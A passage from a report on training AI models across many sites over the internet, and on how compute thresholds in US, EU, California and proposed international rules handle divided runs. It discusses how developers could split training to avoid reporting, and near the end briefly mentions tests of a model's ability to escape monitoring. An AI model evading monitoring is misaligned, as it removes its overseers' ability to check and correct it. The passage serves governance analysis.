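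The system worked well when servers joined or left one at a time. When four of the twelve servers failed at once, training became less stable, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint.

#### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues published in March 2026, has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The run used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and was, according to its developers, the largest of its kind. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, with an average of 16.9 and a maximum of 20 per round. A program tested samples of the submitted changes to see whether they improved the model, and a blockchain coordinated the participants, who received rewards for useful work.

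Each participant needed at least eight B200 chips. The model and its training data structures need about 1.16 terabytes of memory, at Wojdyla's figure of 16 bytes per parameter, and eight B200s have about 1.6 terabytes. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo allow more participants, but each one must still hold the whole model in memory. A larger model would therefore require a bigger cluster at every site, unless the participants split the model between them.

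In each round, the participants computed for 20 minutes, completing 30 local steps, and then spent an average of 70 seconds on everything else, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give bandwidth limits for each node of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At that upload limit, sending the 2 gigabytes of compressed changes would take about 145 seconds, which is more than the 70 seconds reported. Either the limits applied to each chip's connection rather than to the whole node, or the participants had faster connections than the paper suggests. Uploading the uncompressed changes at the stated limit would have taken almost six hours.

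The run had fewer participants than expected, which lengthened the training schedule. Late in the run, the developers reduced the size of the outer update after progress had slowed.

#### Pluralis-8B

In July 2026, Avraham and colleagues reported a training run that used far weaker machines. The run trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. Contributors connected 330 nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards, over the internet.

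A consumer card could not have held the whole model during training, so Agora, the system behind the run, divided the model's layers into seven stages and gave each node one stage. Each batch of text passed through a node at every stage, and the corrections then travelled back through the stages. These messages would have been too large for home connections, so the system compressed them to about a hundredth of their usual size. Nodes assigned the same stage trained separately and averaged a small part of their parameters in the background.

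For each unit of available computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a central cluster of H100s. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. The model's error during training stayed close to that of a centrally trained reference model. This comparison is fairer than those available for the other two runs. In smaller tests, training worked less well when fewer than about 85% of the nodes took part in the averaging.

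Splitting the model across sites may work better as models grow. According to Epoch AI, the computation in each stage grows with the square of the width of the model's layers, while the data passed between stages grows only in proportion to the width. Larger models therefore have coarser granularity, meaning more computation for each unit of data sent, much as larger sets of equations did on Avalon.

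### Results against centrally trained models

Lidin and colleagues tested several models under the same conditions. The table includes Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that the Psyche project trained over the internet. The FLOP figures use the estimate above. MMLU has exam questions with four possible answers, ARC-Challenge has school science questions, and HellaSwag has short passages to complete.

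| Model | Training | FLOP | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% | 44.8% | 70.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Central | 8 × 10²² | 41.7% | 45.1% | 76.2% |
| Consilience | Internet | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 31.1% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 56.8% | 80.6% |
| K2 | Central | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Central | 8 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 57.4% | 84.3% |

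INTELLECT-1 did worse on all seven tests the researchers ran than LLaMA-2-7B, which was trained with only about 40% more computation. Consilience used nearly five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 but did no better than guessing on MMLU. Covenant-72B performed about as well as centrally trained models that had used somewhat more computation.

The models were also trained on different text, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training method. Lidin and colleagues attribute Covenant-72B's lower scores on HellaSwag mainly to differences in data and training recipes. The same differences could equally explain its advantage on MMLU, because datasets have improved since Meta released LLaMA 2 in 2023. Even so, the result is good evidence that a large model can be trained with infrequent, heavily compressed exchanges without serious loss of quality.

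The models it is compared with in the table are old, however, and centralized training runs have become much larger. In September 2026, the open research project Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters on a single cluster. The model uses only 23 billion of them for each token, and the plan is to train it on 18 trillion tokens (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). Training would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times Covenant-72B's total. Compared with Covenant-72B, the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, used about 75 times as much compute in 2024, and xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI considered the largest known run in late 2025, used about a thousand times as much.

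Fast links do not guarantee high utilisation. Marin's run used only 21.5% of its chips' peak performance, according to Wojdyla, well below the figure for INTELLECT-1, which was trained over the internet. The models are too different for this comparison to show which network is better. Marin's is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many specialised parts and so does less arithmetic per unit of data it moves.

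### Reinforcement learning

The runs described so far were pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the training computers adjust the parameters to make the better answers more likely.

Generating answers for reinforcement learning is easier to spread over many sites because the machines doing it don't need to communicate with one another. Each needs a recent copy of the model and sends back only text. A 32-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter is 64 gigabytes, which a machine can download in about nine minutes at 1 gigabit per second. An answer of 10,000 tokens is perhaps 40 kilobytes. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, machines keep generating answers with an older version of the model, often two to five updates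 behind, while they download the next one, so slow links cause little waiting.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training run that Prime Intellect spread over many sites, using one system to distribute new versions of the model and another to check that untrusted contributors had done the work correctly. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes generated answers used to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B. Prime Intellect discarded groups of answers in which none was better than the others, because they gave no useful signal. As a result, generating answers took four times as much computation as adjusting the model, and most of the work could run on scattered machines.

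The run showed that the arrangement worked technically, but the model may not have improved. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They say the cause could be either the decentralised training or more general problems with the reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect trained a larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

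### How far internet training could grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold in size since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest AI training runs overall had grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the largest decentralised runs would match the largest runs overall in about five and a half years. The estimate depends heavily on early projects, which were so small that rapid growth was relatively easy.

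Bandwidth still allows for larger training runs. Epoch AI calculated that stronger compression would have let INTELLECT-1's developers train a model eight times as large over the same links. Because larger models also need more text, such a run would use about 64 times the computation. Sending data while computation continues could allow another fourfold increase, bringing the total to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nobody has tested all these techniques together at that scale, and their effects on model quality could add up.

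Finding enough chips is harder. The largest active network Epoch AI found had about 1/300 the training speed of a leading AI data centre. Epoch AI used two earlier examples of pooled computing to judge how much such networks could grow. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, a network could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, and Epoch AI estimated that a similar investment in AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

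These examples imply that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as large, a range too wide to serve as a forecast. Even the lower figure may be too high, since Kryś and colleagues warn that Folding@home's raw speed does not translate directly into AI training. Epoch AI concluded that training frontier models over the internet was technically feasible, but that decentralised developers were unlikely to gather enough computing power to do it this decade.

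### Linking very large data centres

A company that owns several data centres can lay its own fibre between them and keep using ordinary data parallelism. According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across more than one data centre, though neither company has published the distances. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Nvidia tested the approach on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

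The same study works out what a much larger system would need, using the example of 23 data centres near existing power plants in the eastern United States, with a combined power supply of 10 gigawatts and a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. Over 100 days, the sites would complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the size of Grok 4's. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and the sites would exchange gradients at every step.

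Each training step would take about 4.8 seconds because each batch would contain 1.1 billion tokens. To add no more than 5% to the training time, each gradient exchange would have to finish within about a quarter of a second. Light needs about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, so distance would not prevent this. The gradient would contain about 1.1 petabits, and sending it in roughly 190 milliseconds would require links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable.

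Epoch AI puts the cost of the fibre and switches at about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, excluding chips. The network could still be hard to build, since the owner would need permits in many places and would have more equipment that could fail. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to prefer single large campuses and to link distant sites mainly when they cannot get enough power in one place.

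The calculation also depends on very large batches. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an earlier Epoch AI analysis, estimates that data movement begins to limit training beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, even without long distances between sites. Larger batches might raise that limit by giving the chips more work between exchanges, but beyond a certain size, a larger batch adds little to what the model learns at each step. Epoch AI extrapolated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from published experiments on much smaller training runs, and DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million tokens. If the largest useful batch is smaller than Epoch AI's figure, the 23 sites would have to exchange gradients more often and would need either faster links or a method such as DiLoCo.

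## Thresholds on training runs and clusters: what each one adds up

Thresholds for AI training apply either to the total number of operations used to train a model or to the maximum combined speed of the machines in a cluster. The total for a model includes operations performed at every site, but a cluster is usually defined as the machines in a single data centre.

### The rules and their definitions

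President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, used both measures. Developers had to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations to the government and describe their cybersecurity and risk management, as Rahman explains in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

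The order also required companies to report any cluster whose machines were in a single data centre, whose network ran at more than 100 gigabits per second and whose theoretical peak was at least 10²⁰ operations per second. About 100,000 H100 chips have that peak in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of peak, they would complete 10²⁶ operations, enough for a reportable training run, in 29 days.

Unlike the MTOPS rules, the executive order counted the combined computing capacity of networked machines, whether the network was Ethernet or a proprietary design. But it did not combine the capacity of machines in different data centres.

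The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold for training computation but not for clusters. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. According to Ansari, the developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. The Act's recitals, which explain how to read its articles, count pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data toward the total.

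The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines let developers estimate total training compute in two ways. They can multiply the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that peak in use, or they can work from the model's size and the amount of training data. Neither calculation depends on where the chips are.

The Commission may adjust the threshold, but the Act contains no formula for doing so. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly.

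California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) already uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to the National Law Review, the law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above that level. The strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026).

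The most restrictive scheme is a proposed international agreement. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, drafted it in 2025. According to a summary by Rahman, who also works at MIRI, countries would ban pre-training above 10²⁴ operations and fine-tuning above 10²³, and would monitor training between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would also have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

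That cluster limit is about 6,000 times lower than the one in the executive order. Running at 40% of peak performance, 16 H100s would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The limit would therefore prevent anyone from completing a banned run quickly on a single unregistered cluster. Its drafters chose it partly to make training across several such clusters difficult. It would also apply to many organisations with no plans to train a large model, since 16 H100s fit in two ordinary servers.

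### One run at ten sites

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and divides the work evenly among ten data centres. Each has 20,000 H100s, with a combined peak of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The Commission's hardware calculation gives the total:

200,000 chips × 2.5 million seconds × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 = 2 × 10²⁶

The run takes 29 days, and each site performs 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The table shows how the different rules would apply.

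| Rule | Threshold | Figure for this run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, training run | 10²⁶ operations | 2 × 10²⁶ | Covered |
| Executive Order 14110, cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre | 2 × 10¹⁹ at each site | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | 2 × 10²⁶ | Covered |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | 2 × 10²⁶ | Covered |
| Scher and colleagues, ban on pre-training | 10²⁴ operations | 2 × 10²⁶ | Banned |
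| Scher and colleagues, cluster register | 16 H100s | 20,000 H100s at each site | All ten sites registered |

Under the executive order's cluster rule, the developer would have nothing to report, although the same 200,000 chips in one building would have had a peak twice the reporting threshold. An inspector who measured all ten sites correctly would still find no reportable cluster, because the definition left out the connections between sites.

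The rules on total computation have no such gap, because dividing the run does not change its total. A developer who left out nine of the sites would be making a false report, but this would be hard to detect. According to Ansari, neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical means of checking a developer's figure or discovering an unreported run. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary agreements with developers and has no such means either.

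The register proposed by Scher and colleagues would be in between. Its lower registration limit would let officials know about all ten data centres, but it would list them as ten separate clusters of 20,000 chips. Officials would still have to discover that the clusters were working on one model.

A rule can also define connected sites as a single site. The American export rule of November 2026 does this for "linked data centers", but officials can apply such a definition only if they know the sites are linked.

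Shared projects raise another problem because SB 53 places its duties on a person who trains a model. In the ten-site example, that is clearly the developer, even if other companies own the buildings. But Kryś and colleagues warn that if many volunteers trained a model without a coordinator, there might be no obvious party to hold accountable.

Existing internet runs are also well below the legal thresholds. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's 10²⁵ operations and about a two-hundredth of California's 10²⁶. It would have been in the range that Scher and colleagues want to monitor, and its participants would have had to register, since each needed at least eight B200 chips, which are roughly as fast as 18 H100s. Pluralis-8B was in the same range, but most of its nodes were consumer graphics cards, which would have been below the registration limit. Officials would have needed another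 way to learn of that run, although its developers did publish it.

### When several cloud companies share one job

Many developers rent their chips. A developer who wants to avoid oversight might divide one training job among several cloud providers so that none sees more than part of it. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit. Training methods that require only occasional data exchange make it more feasible, though Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try.

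If ten companies owned the ten sites in the example, each would see a customer using 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of California's threshold. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the warning were set at half the limit, none of the ten companies would issue one. If they pooled their figures, they would find that the customer had used twice the limit.

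For billing and fraud detection, providers already record the type and number of chips a customer uses, how long they run, how they are connected and how much power they draw. Ansari considers these records the most readily available source of information, but each provider's records cover only its own customers, which leaves out companies that train on their own machines, as the largest developers often do.

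Providers can also try to recognise training from the outside. Classifiers trained on measurements such as power consumption, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Their accuracy falls when a customer spreads the work over several providers, and nobody has tested them systematically against customers who want to conceal their activity. A provider might also notice that a group of rented machines regularly exchanges large amounts of data with machines elsewhere. Kryś and colleagues think this could reveal a divided run, but probably only if providers share information.

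Identity checks would make records from different companies easier to combine. Executive Order 14110 called for American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have gone further. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have required cluster operators to know their customers and to be able to shut down machines used to train an advanced model.

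Checks by separate companies are still of limited use. A customer rejected by one provider can go to another, perhaps in a different country, and can sign contracts through different companies. For this reason, Ansari includes beneficial ownership (the people who ultimately control a customer) among the details that providers should verify. Someone would also have to receive all the records and add them up. A regulator is probably better placed to do this, because competing providers have good reasons not to show one another their customers' usage. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with the risk.

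### Tracking chips and finding unreported sites

Other proposals would track the chips themselves. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so governments could record each chip when it leaves the factory and follow it to its owner. Barnett, another MIRI researcher, argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that tracking new chips this way would be much easier than finding those already sold. Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace because they may leave no formal sales records. Barnett also wants the next generation of chips to run only after securely confirming their location.

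A location check would show that a group of chips was at an unregistered site, but not what they were computing. Chips could instead count their own operations. The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner might be able to tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take between 18 months and four years to develop, then another four years to become common enough.

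Governments could also reduce the number of places they need to watch. Barnett suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent computing from large data centres instead. A few companies would then control more of the world's computing. Kryś and colleagues, by contrast, see a benefit in decentralised training, which could spread control over AI more widely and let people contribute private data without handing it over.

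Rahman proposes that registration depend on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. A memory threshold would limit the size of the model that an unregistered site could hold. Participants could still split a model between sites, as the Pluralis-8B contributors did, so the threshold would make a distributed run harder but not impossible. It could also require more owners to register machines used for other data-intensive work.

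Electricity use can reveal large sites. With cooling and other equipment, an H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so each site in the ten-site example would draw about 28 megawatts. Utilities would know about a load of that size, and satellites could detect the heat. Small runs are much harder to notice. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often such readings would produce false alarms.

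Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for traffic from training spread across different locations, but acknowledges that a competent adversary might evade detection. Intelligence agencies could search for such operations directly.

People and money may be easier to follow than data traffic. However many sites a run uses, somebody has to plan it, pay for the chips and employ engineers who understand the whole system. Those engineers may know the run's total computation even if it can't be seen from any single site. Rahman recommends rewarding or protecting whistleblowers and using forensic accounting, which traces hidden purchases through financial records. Barnett proposes legal protection for employees who report a violation, interviews with staff and permanent inspectors like those at American nuclear power plants.

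An international agreement would also require governments to let rivals inspect sensitive sites, some of them military. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. He does not expect today's leaders to accept similar checks on AI unless they come to see them as necessary to avoid a catastrophe.

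In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose adding up computing by company instead of by site. Each company would keep a database of all its workloads, recording each one's chip-hours, chip type and purpose, and would publish a summary. Ten data centres with one owner would then appear in one account. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version could not withstand determined cheating, but estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. That accuracy might be enough to show whether a company had shifted most of its computing from research to serving customers. It would be less useful for enforcing a limit on single runs. For a company performing 10²⁷ operations a year, 6% would be 6 × 10²⁵, six times the EU threshold.

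### How serious the problem is

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, doubts that AI can be governed as a separate technology. He argues in *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025) that what people call AI grew out of a worldwide system of computers, networks, data and software, and that governing it comprehensively would mean controlling that whole system. The monitoring proposals partly support this view. To find every distributed training run, governments might have to examine cloud customers, university servers and internet traffic, most of which have nothing to do with training large models.

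But most existing laws apply only to the largest developers, which are few and visible. Rahman notes that a data centre big enough for a leading model is too large and uses too much power to hide. According to Barnett, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Kryś and colleagues expect the companies that own them to stay ahead, because those companies can adopt any useful method that smaller groups invent and because low-communication training does not reduce the computing a model needs.

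SB 53's strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Such a company has little to gain from dividing a training run to avoid a transparency report. Its employees, investors, auditors and customers would notice a major new model, and false statements about catastrophic risks can bring penalties of up to $1 million. *Trust but Verify* describes the law's approach as trusting developers to manage and disclose risks while giving public bodies the power to check their claims.

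A ban is different because a developer who wanted to break it would have a strong reason to hide. Rahman's modelling, which extrapolates from smaller experiments, suggests that developers could exceed training thresholds using sites below registration limits, though at extra cost. The concentration of chips gives limited reassurance because, as Barnett points out, even a small share of the world's chips could be enough for a dangerous run if the total supply is large.

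Divided runs are therefore a minor problem for laws that require well-known companies to publish information, but a serious one for an agreement that has to detect every violation.

### More capable models below the threshold

Thresholds on training have another weakness because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. A capable model can therefore fall below a threshold even if it is trained in one building under full inspection.

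In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress and argues that training computation is no longer a sufficient indicator of what a model can do. Another Anthropic employee clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, so most of the models fall below 10²⁶ even by SB 53's broad method of counting.

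Many people had expected the opposite. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by the business professor Ethan Mollick that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. The law firm Orrick warned in its guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that more models could cross the threshold as computing became cheaper and investment grew. Ansari reports that the computation used for leading models had been doubling about every six months. A fixed threshold can therefore come to cover ordinary models while still missing capable ones.

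Estimates of the narrowing effect vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, which imply that the computation needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, a three- to fourfold reduction each year. At the slower rate, performance that took 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the executive order would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, less than half the EU threshold. Barnett gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, a requirement of 10²⁶ would fall to 10²⁵ in about seven months.

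Officials had to keep raising the MTOPS thresholds because faster computers became common, but a training threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability has to fall. Each reduction brings in more developers, including some whose models are far from the state of the art. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations could burden smaller developers and favour better-funded laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his claim that leading models used about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed limit. Kaplan's disclosure four days later showed that the gap was less than tenfold for most of the year's Claude models.

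Algorithmic progress also increases the number of sites that an agreement limiting training has to monitor. If a dangerous model requires fewer operations, it can be trained on fewer chips, so smaller clusters need monitoring too. Barnett thinks limits on computing would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict not only large runs but also research into more efficient AI and distributed training. Restrictions on research would be hard to verify, since a small group can work on an algorithm without a data centre.

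*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figures covered most Claude models, and that the strongest might have used more. As a hypothetical, he calculated that if one of those had needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods were three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ to match it. Nesov had previously guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ for some of the models that now seem to have used less than 10²⁶. Kaplan says that public estimates of Anthropic's training computation have typically been too high. So even careful outsiders could not determine the total for well-known models from a company that was not trying to hide them.

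Training totals also exclude the computation a model uses once it is in use, and reasoning models can often solve harder problems if they run for longer. Barnett notes that a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a cluster of only a few, so a limit on training does not control a model that already exists.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing limits on pre-training loss instead of computation. Pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. It would take account of better algorithms, because it measures the result of pre-training rather than the computation used. But it doesn't reflect improvements made after pre-training. According to Radar Digital, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5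 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. The scores come from tests with different settings, so small differences may mean little. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

Anthropic would instead combine tests of a finished model's capabilities with tests of its ability to escape monitoring and a measure of how much AI contributes to developing new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the company's internal work. These tests would give the same result whether a model was trained at one site or ten, but evaluators would have to know that the model exists.

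California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions, which include the law's threshold, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. According to the department's page on the law, it must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A threshold on operations meets the first requirement well, since a developer can calculate the planned total in advance, but it meets the second poorly, as Anthropic's figures show. Capability tests would be easier for outsiders to repeat if they had access to the model, but nobody can run them until the model exists.
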